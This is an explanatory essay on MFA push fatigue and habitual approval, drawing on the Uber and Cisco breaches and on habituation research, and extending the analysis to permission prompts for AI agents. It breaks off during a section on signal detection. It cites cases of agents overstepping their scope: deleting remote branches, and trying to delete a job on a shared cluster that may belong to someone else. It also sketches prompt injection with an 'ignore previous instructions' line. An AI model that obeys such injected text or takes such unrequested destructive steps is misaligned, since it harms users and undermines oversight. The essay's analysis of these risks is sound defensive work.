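# MFA fatigue, habitual approval and the limits of asking humans to confirm

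## What a human confirmation is meant to prove

Many computer systems ask a person to approve a sensitive step before they carry it out. The most familiar case is the login. At the University of California, Irvine, a student who wants to use the computing school's servers enters a user name and password on a web page. If the password is right, a service called Duo sends a notification with two buttons, Approve and Deny, to the phone registered for that account. The student taps Approve and gets in. In *DuoLungo*, Prapty and Tsudik (2026) examined nine months of login records from more than 2,500 people there. Excluding the slowest 5% of cases, the average time between the system accepting the password and accepting the tap was 7.82 seconds.

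Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires users to prove their identity with something besides a password when they log in. A proof can be something the user knows, such as a password or PIN; something the user has, such as a phone or a bank card; or something the user is, such as a fingerprint. Cash machines have long combined a card with a PIN. In a push approval, the user provides the second proof by tapping "approve" on a phone notification. Push approvals are appealing because the user no longer has to copy a code from the phone to the login screen.

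### The confirmation loop

A push approval is one example of a human confirmation loop, in which a system pauses before a sensitive action, asks a person whether to proceed, and follows the answer. The loop has four steps.

1. Something triggers a request. In a login, the trigger is a correct password, whoever typed it.
2. A message reaches a person. This is the confirmation request. It may show where the login came from, or very little beyond the two buttons.
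3. The person answers, by approving, refusing or ignoring the message.
4. The system acts on the answer. An approval opens the account. A refusal keeps it shut, and so, in the usual design, does silence.

In *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop*, Cranor built a checklist for security designers on a similar chain, in which a communication reaches a human receiver and triggers some behaviour. The person may not notice the message, understand it or care about it, and an attacker may tamper with it on the way. Cranor advised keeping people out of the loop wherever possible and relying on them mainly where they know something that software has trouble working out. That fairly describes why a login system asks for confirmation, since the server can check a password but only the account's owner knows whether they are trying to log in.

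The same loop now applies to AI agents. An AI agent is a program in which a large language model chooses and carries out a series of steps towards a goal, without a person directing each one. The model acts by writing structured requests, known as tool calls, which the surrounding software executes, for example to run a command, edit a file or fetch a web page. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a manual mode in which it asks the user before it runs most commands or changes files. Such a confirmation request is also called a permission prompt. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveys the ways users control agents and finds that only runtime approval halts the agent to hand the user a decision. Designers of these approvals can choose how each of the first three steps of the loop works: what triggers a prompt, how much it shows about the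 action, and which answers it offers.

### Three claims behind a yes

A system that acts on a person's approval assumes at least one of three things: that the right person is present, that they started the request, or that they understand the result and want it. Designers can easily treat one tap as evidence of all three.

A tap is decent evidence of presence. The notification goes to one registered phone, so somebody holding that phone must have responded. *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, the current standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), therefore classes the phone as "something you have". But the tap only shows control of the phone. The owner's presence is inferred from that, since a roommate who can unlock the phone could also tap. The tap also places the person at the phone, which may be far from the screen where someone typed the password.

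A single tap does not prove that the person tapping began the login. In *Bypassing Push-based Second Factor and Passwordless Authentication with Human-Indistinguishable Notifications*, Jubur, Shrestha and colleagues (2021) pointed out that nothing in an ordinary push notification ties it to the browser window where the user's login is waiting. They then tested how an attacker could exploit this. Twenty people each performed 32 logins. In half of these, one notification arrived. In the other half, a simulated attacker who had the password logged in moments after the participant, and the attacker's notifications appeared above the participant's own.

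Participants approved 98.4% of the ordinary logins. In about 68% of the attacks, they also approved the attacker's notification, even though it showed a different location and network address from their own and the researchers had advised them to check those details. When the attacker's notification showed the same details as the participant's, the figure rose to about 99%. This was a small laboratory study with pretend accounts, and the attacker has to know roughly when the victim logs in. But when the details matched, nothing on the screen would have let even a careful person tell the two requests apart, so the 99% does not depend on carelessness.

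An attacker who times requests poorly succeeds much less often than one who times them well, but still often enough to keep trying. *Defend your users from MFA fatigue attacks* (Weinert, 2022) reports from Microsoft's studies that about 1% of users accept a simple approval request on the first try. A simple approval is one the user can give without knowing anything about the session behind it. At that rate, an attacker with 10,000 stolen passwords for accounts protected this way would get into about 100 of them after sending each user one request. According to Uber's *Security update* (2022), the contractor whose tap let an attacker into Uber in 2022 was the account's rightful owner but had not started the login.

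NIST uses the term "authentication intent" for a process in which the user must respond explicitly to each request. This is meant to stop malware from using a phone or security key without the owner's knowledge. The term can mislead, because a tap on Approve fits the definition no matter who typed the password. For assurance that the person is taking part in the session, NIST also requires a secret to pass between the login screen and the phone, as in number matching, where the user types into the phone a number shown on the login screen. NIST no longer accepts a weaker method, in which the user compares two codes and taps to approve, because people are liable to tap without comparing.

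Finally, a confirmation is meant to prove that the user understands what they are approving. Logins require little understanding, since everybody knows that a yes opens the account. With an AI agent, understanding is the most important thing to prove. The user started the task but did not choose the particular step, so they can only partly answer "did you start this?", and the confirmation needs to show that they want the step's consequences.

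A permission prompt may not give the user enough information to judge what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) traced 31 of the 290 reports it examined to approval prompts that told the user too little, typically because they showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks like routine installation, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. A person can read and recognise that command and sincerely approve it without knowing what it will do.

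Clearer wording would not fix every case. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) concerns harm that arises from a combination of steps, which a person approving one action at a time cannot see. For example, a well-informed person may approve an agent's request to read a salary file and then its request to post to a public page, because each is fine by itself, yet together the two actions would leak the salaries.

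A one-tap approval proves at most that someone was present. Proving anything more depends on what the request shows and what the person must do to approve it.

### Approval rate and catch rate

We need a few more terms to judge how well a confirmation loop works. A false approval is the approval of a request the person should have refused, and a false refusal is the refusal of a request that was fine. The base rate is the share of all requests that are harmful. The approval rate is the share of all requests the person approves. The catch rate is the share of harmful requests the person refuses.

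Any system that logs answers can compute an approval rate, but a catch rate is harder to compute because it requires knowing which requests were harmful.

Suppose that 1,000 requests arrive and 10 of them are harmful, a base rate of 1%. Two imaginary reviewers each approve 970.

| | Attentive reviewer | Inattentive reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Good requests approved | 970 | 961 |
| Good requests refused (false refusals) | 20 | 29 |
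| Harmful requests approved (false approvals) | 0 | 9 |
| Harmful requests refused | 10 | 1 |
| **Approval rate** | **97%** | **97%** |
| **Catch rate** | **100%** | **10%** |

Both reviewers approved 97% of the requests, but one refused all ten harmful requests along with 20 harmless ones, while the other approved nine of the ten harmful ones. A flawless reviewer would have approved 990 requests, or 99%, slightly more than either of them did.

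The algebra shows how general this is. Write *b* for the base rate, *c* for the catch rate and *f* for the share of good requests that the person refuses. Then

approval rate = (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*) + *b*(1 − *c*).

The approval rate depends on the catch rate multiplied by *b*, the base rate of harmful requests. If *b* is 1%, catching every harmful request instead of none lowers the approval rate by only one percentage point, and a slight change in how often the person refuses good requests is enough to hide that difference. The approval rate is more informative when harmful requests are common. If 10% of requests are harmful and a reviewer refuses only 3% of all requests, the reviewer cannot have caught more than three in ten of the harmful ones. A high approval rate is therefore evidence of carelessness only when combined with an estimate of the base rate.

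Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the widely quoted figure that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. The company takes this as a sign that many users click by reflex, but grants that most of the prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. If so, the figure is compatible with either column of the table. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code submits for approval, against 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that they read plans more closely, but people also reject plans for many reasons that have nothing to do with danger.

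A long run of approvals does not show that users have come to trust the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to get on with the work.

The 97% figure does not show how vigilant people are. Measuring vigilance directly requires planting a harmful request and seeing how people respond. Anthropic commissioned a test that replaced one prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Of 1,053 paid testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The testers were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing manual approval with an automated check, so the exact figure may not carry over to ordinary use.

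### When an agent asks

An AI agent has reason to ask a person in two situations: when it plans a risky step, and when it doubts an instruction.

An agent can take a risky step even when no attacker is involved. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from the company's log of its own agents' misbehaviour. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning disused parallel versions of some code. The agent issued a command to delete branches on the remote server, though the user may have meant only local copies. Another user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent searched a shared cluster for the job with the closest name and tried to delete it, though it could have been somebody else's.

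An AI agent may doubt an instruction because much of the text it reads comes from people with no authority to direct it. A principal is a person or organisation whose instructions the agent is meant to follow. Anthropic counts three for its Claude models: itself, the operators who build products on them, and the end users. Prompt injection is text planted in material an agent reads so that the agent will treat it as an instruction. For example, a web page might contain a line telling the agent to ignore its previous instructions and to download and run a script. An agent that cannot tell whether such a line came from a principal could stop and ask.

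In all these cases, as with the login, asking the user looks like the natural remedy because the user knows which branches, which job, and whether the strange instruction was theirs. Much current policy assumes that this remedy works. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, note that the EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight as a primary way of reducing risk, and that vendors design agents to ask users for approval as they run. They object that having an overseer does not make oversight reliable, and that too few people ask whether reliable oversight is possible in a given system. The question is how much protection asking a human gives when an AI agent doubts an instruction or plans a risky step.

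## Push bombing and the 2022 Uber breach

The best-known way to defeat human confirmation is push bombing. An attacker who already has someone's password keeps trying to log in, and each attempt sends the account's owner a request, until the owner approves one. Security companies also call this MFA fatigue, MFA spamming or prompt bombing.

The attacker needs a working password, and stolen passwords are cheap. Criminals collect them with infostealers, malicious programs that copy saved passwords from an infected computer. Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* describes sellers who bundle these passwords for online marketplaces and give out free samples daily or weekly to attract customers. The victim's employer may never notice the infection, since Verizon found that 46% of the infected machines with possible company logins were not managed by any company.

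If the owner refuses or ignores a request, the attacker starts another login. Unless the system limits attempts, a refusal barely hinders the attacker, and a single approval lets them in. They may never have to ask again, because someone who is logged in can often register their own phone for future approvals.

Refusing a request doesn't stop the stolen password from working. As Weinert pointed out, repeated requests mean that the attacker has the user's correct password. A refusal from the owner is therefore good evidence of a theft. If the system only logs the refusal as another failed login, that evidence goes unused and the attacker can keep sending requests.

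### Floods, well-timed requests and false helpers

Push bombing comes in three main forms, and people say yes to them for different reasons.

Push bombing is named for the flood of login prompts it sends. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that investigated major incidents, examined the tactic in its *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023). The review covers a loose network of hackers, some of them teenagers, who broke into dozens of well-known companies and agencies in 2021 and 2022. The Board found that they spammed employees with login prompts, sometimes late at night, until someone approved one. Some systems ask for approval by phone call instead of a notification. InfoQ's *Multi-Factor Authentication Fatigue Key Factor in Uber Breach* repeats advice that a security researcher attributed to Lapsus$, which is to call an employee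 a hundred times at one in the morning while he is trying to sleep. Someone who gives in may well suspect that something is wrong but approves the login to make the interruptions stop.

Other attackers send only a few requests and time them carefully. Duncan Greatwood, who runs the security company Xage, said in Dark Reading's *Uber* that his company sees both frequent requests in the middle of the night and sparser ones spread over a few days. Someone who gets a request while starting work may approve it without being worn down, because they mistake it for their own login or for a program signing in again in the background.

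In the third form, the attacker also contacts the person and pretends to help. The Cyber Safety Review Board found a few cases in which attackers posed as help desk staff in chat messages and encouraged employees to approve the prompts. The employee may think hard about the request and still approve it, because the attacker has supplied a false explanation. A flood of prompts makes that explanation more believable, because the employee can see that something is wrong with their account and the supposed IT worker already knows about it.

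Attackers now use the same tactic without any login approvals. Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026) describes criminals who sign employees up to spam services until their inboxes overflow, then pose as the "help desk" on Microsoft Teams and offer to fix the problem if the employees share their screens. In simulated attacks that companies run on their own staff, lures by phone or text have a median success rate near 2%, against 1.4% for email, though the phone figure is based on only 35 campaigns.

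Some attackers also paid employees and contractors to approve login requests, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board. Warnings and better-designed prompts would not help in these cases, because the account holder knows what approving the request does and wants it to happen. Confirmation only protects a system from outsiders if the person confirming wants to keep them out.

### The Uber breach

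On 15 September 2022, Uber announced a security incident. It published a fuller account four days later. Malware had infected an outside contractor's personal device and exposed the contractor's Uber password, which Uber thought the attacker had probably bought on the dark web. The attacker then tried repeatedly to log in. Each attempt sent the contractor an approval request, which kept the attacker out until the contractor eventually accepted one.

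From there the attacker got into several other employees' accounts, which gave them elevated permissions on internal tools including Slack, the company's chat service, and G-Suite, its office software. The attacker posted a message to a company-wide Slack channel and changed a network setting so that some internal sites showed employees a graphic image.

Uber said the attacker had downloaded some Slack messages and had viewed or downloaded information from a tool its finance team used to manage invoices. The attacker also reached Uber's dashboard at HackerOne, where outside researchers report security flaws, but Uber said it had fixed the flaws in any reports the attacker could read. Uber found no changes to its code and no sign that the attacker had reached the systems that run its apps, its users' accounts, or the databases that hold card numbers, bank details and trip histories. Its investigation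 was still open when it reported these findings.

After the breach, Uber blocked accounts or forced password resets, switched off internal tools, replaced the keys to many internal services, froze its codebase and made employees log in again.

The most repeated details of the breach come from the attacker, not from Uber. According to Vice's *The Uber Hack Shows Push Notification 2FA Has a Downside*, the attacker said he had messaged the contractor on WhatsApp, claimed to work in Uber's IT department and told the contractor to grant him access. The contractor gave in after an hour of pestering. Vice's evidence for this was a screenshot of a chat between the attacker and a security expert. InfoQ, relaying another outlet's report, says the attacker also told a researcher, Corben Leo, about the WhatsApp message. In Leo's version, the attacker told the contractor that the only way to stop the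 notifications, which the attacker himself was sending, was to accept one.

Uber's statement does not mention a WhatsApp message, an hour of requests or a fake IT worker. Press coverage soon mixed the two accounts. InfoQ's opening sentence says Uber disclosed that the attacker posed as Uber IT, and Dark Reading included the WhatsApp message in its summary of Uber's statement.

The attacker had reason to boast, so his story deserves some caution, but it is plausible because it matches what the Cyber Safety Review Board later found about this group of hackers. Uber's account alone suggests that repeated requests wore the contractor down. If the attacker's account is right, the contractor held out until a supposed colleague explained the requests away, and the deception may have contributed more to the breach than the fatigue did.

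One approval from a contractor should not have given the attacker so much access. InfoQ reported that he searched Uber's network and found a script containing an administrator's credentials for the platform that managed Uber's login secrets. The Cyber Safety Review Board lists this kind of script among its examples of badly stored passwords, citing a security company's analysis of the Uber breach. The confirmation request protected the initial login, but after that the attacker could use passwords that other people had stored carelessly.

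### What the courts established

According to Reuters (Tobin, 2023), a London jury found in August 2023 that Arion Kurtaj, then 18, had committed 12 offences, including three counts of blackmail and six under the Computer Misuse Act. He had hacked the finance company Revolut, then Uber two days later, then Rockstar Games, which makes Grand Theft Auto. Prosecutors put the damage to Uber at nearly $3 million.

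Psychiatrists had assessed Kurtaj as unfit to stand trial, so the jury decided whether he had carried out the acts, not whether he was guilty. In December 2023 he received a restricted hospital order with no time limit, according to the City of London Police.

Arion Kurtaj was on bail for earlier hacks when he attacked Uber. *Arion Kurtaj v R*, a later appeal judgment published by the National Archives, records that police first arrested him in January 2022. The court heard that he carried out the September hacks with an Amazon Fire Stick plugged into a hotel television, according to Martin (2023) in *Autistic teen behind spate of Lapsus$ hacks sentenced to indefinite hospital stay*.

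Prosecutors called Kurtaj a key player in Lapsus$, which fits Uber's early suspicion that the group was responsible. But the jury's finding that he hacked Uber doesn't by itself confirm what he told researchers about the WhatsApp message.

### Cisco's breach four months earlier

Cisco, the network equipment company, had suffered a very similar attack in May 2022. It owns Duo, the service behind the Approve and Deny buttons at Irvine, so it knew login approvals better than most victims. Its security research group, Cisco Talos (2022), published a detailed account, so this time the evidence for the false helpers comes from the victim.

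An employee had saved their Cisco password in Chrome, which copied it to their personal Google account. The attacker took over that account and found the password. Over several days, people who spoke English in various accents called the employee, claiming to represent support organisations the employee trusted. The attacker was also sending push requests, and the callers tried to talk the employee into accepting one, which the employee eventually did.

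That approval let the attacker into Cisco's virtual private network (VPN), which staff use to reach internal systems from outside. The attacker then registered several new devices for multi-factor authentication, so later logins no longer depended on the employee. They gained administrator privileges and used them to log in to multiple systems, which alerted Cisco's security team. Before the team removed them, the attacker reached the servers that control logins across the company's network. Cisco confirmed that the attacker stole login data for its staff and the contents of one employee's online folder, which it described as not sensitive.

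The attacker kept trying to get back in for weeks afterwards. Cisco had made everyone change their passwords, and the attacker targeted people who they thought had changed only one character. Talos judged with moderate to high confidence that the attacker was a broker who sold access to other criminals and had ties to Lapsus$.

The passwords leaked from a contractor's own device at Uber and a personal Google account at Cisco, neither of which the companies controlled. The last check was then the person who received the login request on their phone.

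### How often people accept

Two famous breaches don't show how often push bombing works. Several companies have published figures, but they count different things.

The 1% that Weinert reported from Microsoft's studies covers only a user's first request, not repeated ones. IT Brew's *Push notification attacks are up (but so is MFA adoption)* quotes Microsoft's count of about 6,000 MFA fatigue attempts a day between June 2022 and July 2023. Nick Biasini of Cisco Talos told IT Brew that large numbers like this are partly good news, because attackers target the second factor only once companies have adopted it.

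The most detailed data come from Duo, which catalogued 15,000 push attacks between June 2023 and May 2024. Cisco Talos published an analysis of them in June 2024. Users accepted 5% of the attacks, or about 750. An attack can include several requests, so 5% is not the acceptance rate for individual requests. Requests within an attack usually came less than a minute apart. Duo's requests expire after 60 seconds, and the most common reason for failure was that nobody responded.

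Most of the people who accepted had received one to five requests, and only a very small number had received 20 to 50. This shows that people often accept without a long series of requests. It doesn't prove that short attacks work better than long ones, since if most attacks are short, most acceptances will come from short attacks anyway.

The timing of the requests also suggests this. Fraudulent requests in the United States peaked between 8 and 9 a.m. Eastern time, when many people are logging in for the day. Talos concluded that attackers were sending each user a few requests and then moving on to the next, to reach as many people as possible during that hour. The peak shows when attackers send requests, which is not necessarily when people are most likely to accept them. However, attackers can see which attempts succeed and have good reason to adjust their timing.

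A controlled experiment suggests why the morning would suit attackers. Jubur and colleagues found that participants who received an attacker's requests while logging in themselves approved at least two-thirds of them, compared with Microsoft's figure of 1%. The two numbers come from very different settings, so the ratio between them means little. But a gap that wide is hard to explain unless people are much more likely to approve a request when they are expecting one. An attacker who sends requests at half past eight will sometimes coincide with a real login, even without knowing the victim's routine.

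"Habit" therefore describes many of these acceptances better than "fatigue" does. A person who approves the second request of the morning approves requests like it every working day, and this one looks the same. An alarm that went off only after ten requests would have missed most of the acceptances in Duo's data.

Cisco Talos has an incident response team that companies call in after a break-in. In the first quarter of 2024, a user accepting a fraudulent push was the underlying cause in 25% of the team's cases. This is compatible with the 5% in Duo's data because the two percentages have different denominators. Most attacks fail and never lead to an investigation, but the few that succeed can make up a large share of the cases that investigators see.

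Verizon's 2025 report added prompt bombing to its chart of social engineering, or attacks that deceive or pressure people. DomainTools (2025), a company that contributed data to the report, gives the figure as 14% of social engineering incidents. Verizon based the chart on 3,208 incidents and linked prompt bombing's share to a couple of large state-sponsored campaigns that spammed targets worldwide, and to better reporting by its partners. The 14% is therefore weak evidence that the technique was spreading generally, though it does show that state-sponsored hackers use it, and not only teenagers. Palo Alto Networks' *Social Engineering on the Rise* attributes 35% of social engineering cases to methods such as MFA bombing, fraudulent text messages and malicious advertising, a combined figure that doesn't show the rate for any one method.

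### What repeated asking does to the odds

An attacker who can ask again doesn't need a high success rate. Suppose a person approves each fraudulent request with probability *p*, and that each decision is independent of the others. The chance of refusing one request is 1 − *p*. The chance of refusing all of *n* requests is that number multiplied by itself *n* times, or (1 − *p*)^*n*. Everything else is a success for the attacker:

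chance of at least one acceptance = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Number of requests | If *p* is 1% | If *p* is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 23% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% |
| 20 | 18% | 64% |
| 50 | 39% | 92% |

If *p* is 5%, the person catches 95% of the attacker's requests, but an attacker who sends 20 requests still gets in nearly two times out of three. To keep that risk below 10%, the person would have to wrongly approve no more than about one request in 190.

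The 5% column is an illustration, because Duo's 5% applies to whole attacks, and treating it as the chance of accepting each request would overstate the danger. The 1% column is closer to what Microsoft measured, and after five requests it reaches 4.9%, almost exactly Duo's rate per attack. That may be a coincidence, since the companies studied different users and Duo's attacks varied in length. But it means that Microsoft's and Duo's figures could both be right, even though they seem to disagree.

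The same formula applies to an attacker who has 20 employees' passwords and sends each employee one request. If each has a 5% chance of accepting, the chance that at least one accepts is again 64%, and the average number of acceptances is one. The attacker needs only one acceptance if the company's internal systems are as open as Uber's were.

The assumption of independence is wrong, however, and it can make the formula either too high or too low.

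It is too high when people differ in how readily they approve requests. Suppose 5% of a company's employees approve everything and the other 95% never approve a fraudulent request. The average acceptance rate is 5%, as before, but an attacker who picks one employee at random and sends 20 requests still has only a 5% chance of success, because anyone who rejects the first request will reject the other 19. Real people are less extreme, but for a given average, the more they vary, the less an attacker gains by asking the same person again. Verizon's data on simulated phishing emails gives some reason to think that people do vary. The click rate in the median company stays around 1.5% however much training employees receive, and Verizon suggests that those who click may be people who can be fooled every time. Repetition can also put people on guard, so someone who ignores one strange request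 may report the fourth.

The formula underestimates the attacker's chance of success when repeated requests wear people down or the attacker changes tactics. Uber said the requests initially blocked the attacker, but the contractor eventually accepted one. If the acceptance rate starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point with each request, the attacker has about a 43% chance of getting in within ten requests, compared with less than 10% if the acceptance rate stays at 1%. A phone call from someone pretending to help could raise the rate much more abruptly.

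An attacker who asks many people once each doesn't depend on a single person who may always refuse. In the imaginary company where 5% approve everything, 20 requests to one randomly chosen employee succeed 5% of the time, while one request to each of 20 randomly chosen employees succeeds 64% of the time. Employees' responses are not fully independent either, since one who reports a strange request can prompt the security team to warn the rest. But if people differ much in how readily they approve, an attacker with many stolen passwords does better to ask each person a few times and move on, which is what Talos believed the attackers in Duo's data were doing.

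## Why people approve requests by habit

Duo's data suggested that people often accept a fraudulent login request without being worn down first. Research on security warnings, consent dialogs and medical alerts offers two explanations for quick approvals. People may stop paying attention to a message they have seen many times, or harmful requests may be so rare that checking each one is hardly worth the time. Both explanations usually apply, but it helps to distinguish them because redesigning a message can regain people's attention without changing how rare harmful requests are.

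### How attention fades

Habituation means paying less attention to a stimulus that keeps recurring without consequence. People who live beside a railway, for example, stop noticing the trains. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) uses a theory in which the brain forms a mental model of a new stimulus and unconsciously compares later ones with it. If they match, the person relies on the model and pays less attention to the stimulus itself. Someone who dismisses a familiar dialog may therefore be responding mostly to their memory of it.

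Researchers can observe habituation with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in the brain to measure neural activity indirectly. Schneier on Security's *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers* (2015) quotes findings from an early fMRI experiment by Anderson, Vance and colleagues. Activity in the brain's visual processing centres dropped sharply after only the second exposure to a warning, and fell further with more exposures.

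The 2018 study followed 15 people through a working week. Each day they lay in a scanner and looked at 260 images for three seconds each, rating the severity of any warnings. Twenty warnings looked the same every time, while another 20 varied, for example by gaining a symbol or a red background, or by jiggling as they appeared. Participants saw each warning four times a day. The researchers also mixed in new images of ordinary software to distinguish habituation from general tiredness, which would dull the response to new images too.

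An eye tracker counted how often each person's gaze came to rest on part of an image. The average fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth, a drop of about 19%. Attention only partly recovered overnight. Attention to the warnings that changed their appearance fell more slowly.

People who look less at a warning don't necessarily make worse decisions about it, because someone who knows a warning well may need fewer glances to take it in. Participants in the scanner also faced no consequences for a wrong answer.

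### Three weeks of app warnings

Vance and colleagues tested whether behaviour changes too in a field experiment with 102 students, who used their own Android phones. Every weekday for three weeks, each student visited an app store that the researchers secretly ran, installed three apps and ranked them. Before each download, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told students to reject any app that requested permission to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record from the microphone at any time or sell their browsing data. The students had passed a quiz on this list and knew they could lose their course credit if they reviewed too many dangerous apps.

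At first, students in both groups refused 87% of the apps they should have refused. By the end, this rate had fallen to 55% among students whose warnings always looked the same, but only to 76% among those whose warnings kept changing in appearance. The rates fell even though students saw fewer than five warnings a day on average.

Harmful requests were too common in the experiment for rarity to explain the result. Of the 7,248 warnings, 2,695 (37%) listed a forbidden permission. The students saw harmful requests every day and knew exactly what to look for.

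Some of the decline may have come from students learning that the rule didn't matter, since nothing bad happened to anyone who broke it. But when the experiment ended, they still rated their concern about the forbidden permissions at about six out of seven. Both groups also had the same experience of breaking the rule safely, yet one did better by 21 percentage points, which is hard to explain without attention. It is less clear whether the benefit would last for years, because people could eventually get used to the variety too.

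### Habits learned elsewhere

People can approve a request out of habit even if they have never seen it before. In *Trained to accept?* (2010), Böhme and Köpsell tested this on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. They showed each user one of 12 versions of a consent dialog, varying features such as the politeness of the request and the text on the buttons. The more a version resembled an end-user licence agreement, the legal text that people must accept before they can use many programs, the more users blindly accepted it. Polite wording and buttons that stressed the user's freedom to choose made users less likely to consent.

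Böhme and Köpsell suggest that years of compulsory licence agreements had trained people to accept anything that looked like one. Their evidence is indirect, because they inferred how carefully people were deciding from how long they took and whether they opened the online help. However, these were real users making a real choice, and people who install a privacy tool presumably care more than most about what they agree to.

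Ordinary notifications can have the same effect. *The Fog of Warnings* (Vance, Eargle and colleagues, 2019) reported an online experiment in which people who had grown used to a frequent notification paid less attention to a security warning that appeared only once, and were less likely to heed it. The researchers attributed this to the resemblance between the two messages, not to fatigue. A later study, also titled *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), reported two field experiments and one brain-imaging experiment. It argues that the carry-over can happen even when people can consciously tell a warning from a notification, and found that making warnings look different, or having people respond to them differently, reduces it.

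A count of login requests may understate how habituated someone is. An employee who gets one login request a week also dismisses messages, reminders and app updates all day, on the same phone and with similar taps.

How a system asks also affects the answer. *(Un)informed Consent* (2019) varied the cookie notices that 82,890 visitors saw on a German shopping site over four months. The notice's position, the number of choices and the use of highlighting or pre-ticked boxes affected how people responded. Because agreement depends partly on layout, a company can get more people to agree by redesigning the notice, without persuading them of anything.

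### Permissions that most people did not read

At the time of Felt, Ha and colleagues' *Android Permissions* (2012), Android showed users a list of everything an app could access before they installed it, and they could accept the whole list or cancel. The researchers surveyed 308 Android users. Separately, they watched 25 people install apps on their own phones in a coffee shop, without mentioning their interest in security.

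In both studies, about 17% of people looked at the permissions. Of the 24 people observed directly, four looked, ten knew about the list but didn't look, and ten didn't know it was there. Three of the ten who knew about the list said they used to read it and had stopped, as expected with habituation. Habituation doesn't explain the ten who had never noticed the list, because it is the loss of a response and they had never had one. Two of these ten thought the page contained legal terms, the same association that Böhme and Köpsell suspected.

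Paying more attention would not have been enough to protect many of these people. Only eight of 302 survey respondents (3%) correctly answered all three of their questions about what permissions allowed apps to do. The permission to place phone calls appeared under the heading "Services that cost you money", and nearly a third of the people asked about it thought it let an app charge purchases to their credit card.

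Still, a fifth of the people in the coffee shop could describe a specific time when permissions had made them cancel an installation. But Felt and colleagues also note that about 90% of apps displayed such a warning. People have little reason to stop at a warning that appears on nearly every app, good or bad.

### Alerts that tell clinicians nothing new

Doctors and nurses face a similar problem. When a clinician prescribes a drug that might react badly with another, the medical record system may display an alert, which the clinician can accept or override. Overriding the alert is equivalent to approving a confirmation request, because the clinician goes ahead with the risky step.

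Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The system issued drug alerts and reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations. A typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year and accepted 19% of them. The typical acceptance rate for drug alerts was close to zero.

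The researchers tested two theories of alert fatigue. If clinicians were overloaded, they should accept fewer alerts when they had more to deal with and when more alerts were uninformative. If they were habituating to particular alerts, they should respond well to a new alert at first and less well as the months passed.

The results fit the overload theory better. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders they had already seen for the same patient that year. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference. Of the six new reminders the researchers followed, only one showed an early peak in acceptance followed by a decline. That reminder was about flu vaccines for older people, and acceptance probably fell because patients had already been vaccinated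 elsewhere.

This is evidence against the idea that each new alert gets full attention at first and loses it with repetition, but it is weaker evidence against habituation in general. The brain scans showed the sharpest drop after the second exposure, which monthly averages could easily miss. These clinicians had also seen thousands of similar alerts, so they may already have been habituated to the new ones when they first appeared. Ancker and colleagues acknowledge that such heavy exposure may have left little room for a further decline.

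The study's results suggest that repetition matters partly because a repeated alert rarely tells clinicians anything new. A clinician who has already decided against a treatment for one patient learns nothing from another reminder about it. Clinicians overrode 88% of the reminders that repeated one they had already overridden. The researchers suggest this may be probability matching, in which people respond to a signal roughly as often as responding has proved useful. If so, a low response rate would be a reaction to the quality of the alerts. However, many overrides are medically correct, and the study could not separate those from the mistakes.

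Recent hospital research also links alert fatigue to how useful the alerts are. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, staff described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they had opened a patient's chart for another reason. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviews 48 studies that examined alerts, 30 of which found mainly negative effects. Large numbers of false or unhelpful alerts led some staff to ignore alarms, including ones that could have signalled that a patient was getting worse.

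### The effect of rarity

People are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated this in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005) by asking people to look for tools in cluttered pictures of objects, a task meant to resemble checking luggage at an airport. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

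People missed more tools when tools were rare because they gave up searching sooner, not because the tools were harder to see. At the lowest rate, they typically decided that a picture contained no tool in less time than it took, on average, to find one. In the terms used for confirmation requests, the catch rate fell from 93% to 70% because the base rate fell from 50% to 1%.

Some of these misses may have been slips of the finger. People who have said "no" a hundred times in a row can press the button before they have finished looking, and realise it a moment later. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff let people correct their previous answer, and most of the effect disappeared. But *Even in correctable search, some types of rare targets are frequently missed* (2009), by Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe, found that corrections helped much less with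 realistic images of luggage. A login approval takes effect at once, so someone who notices the slip a second after tapping may be too late to stop it.

A person reading a permission prompt has to decide when to stop looking, as does a person searching a picture, though the two tasks differ. In everyday use, harmful prompts are probably much rarer than one in a hundred.

### When to refuse

Signal detection theory describes how to decide whether something is present when the evidence is uncertain. It gives a rule for when a person should refuse a request.

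As before, *b* is the base rate. Let *L* be the strength of the evidence for harm, meaning how many times more likely the person is to see that evidence when a request is harmful than when it is good. An unfamiliar location that appears in 20% of harmful requests and 2% of good ones has an *L* of 10.

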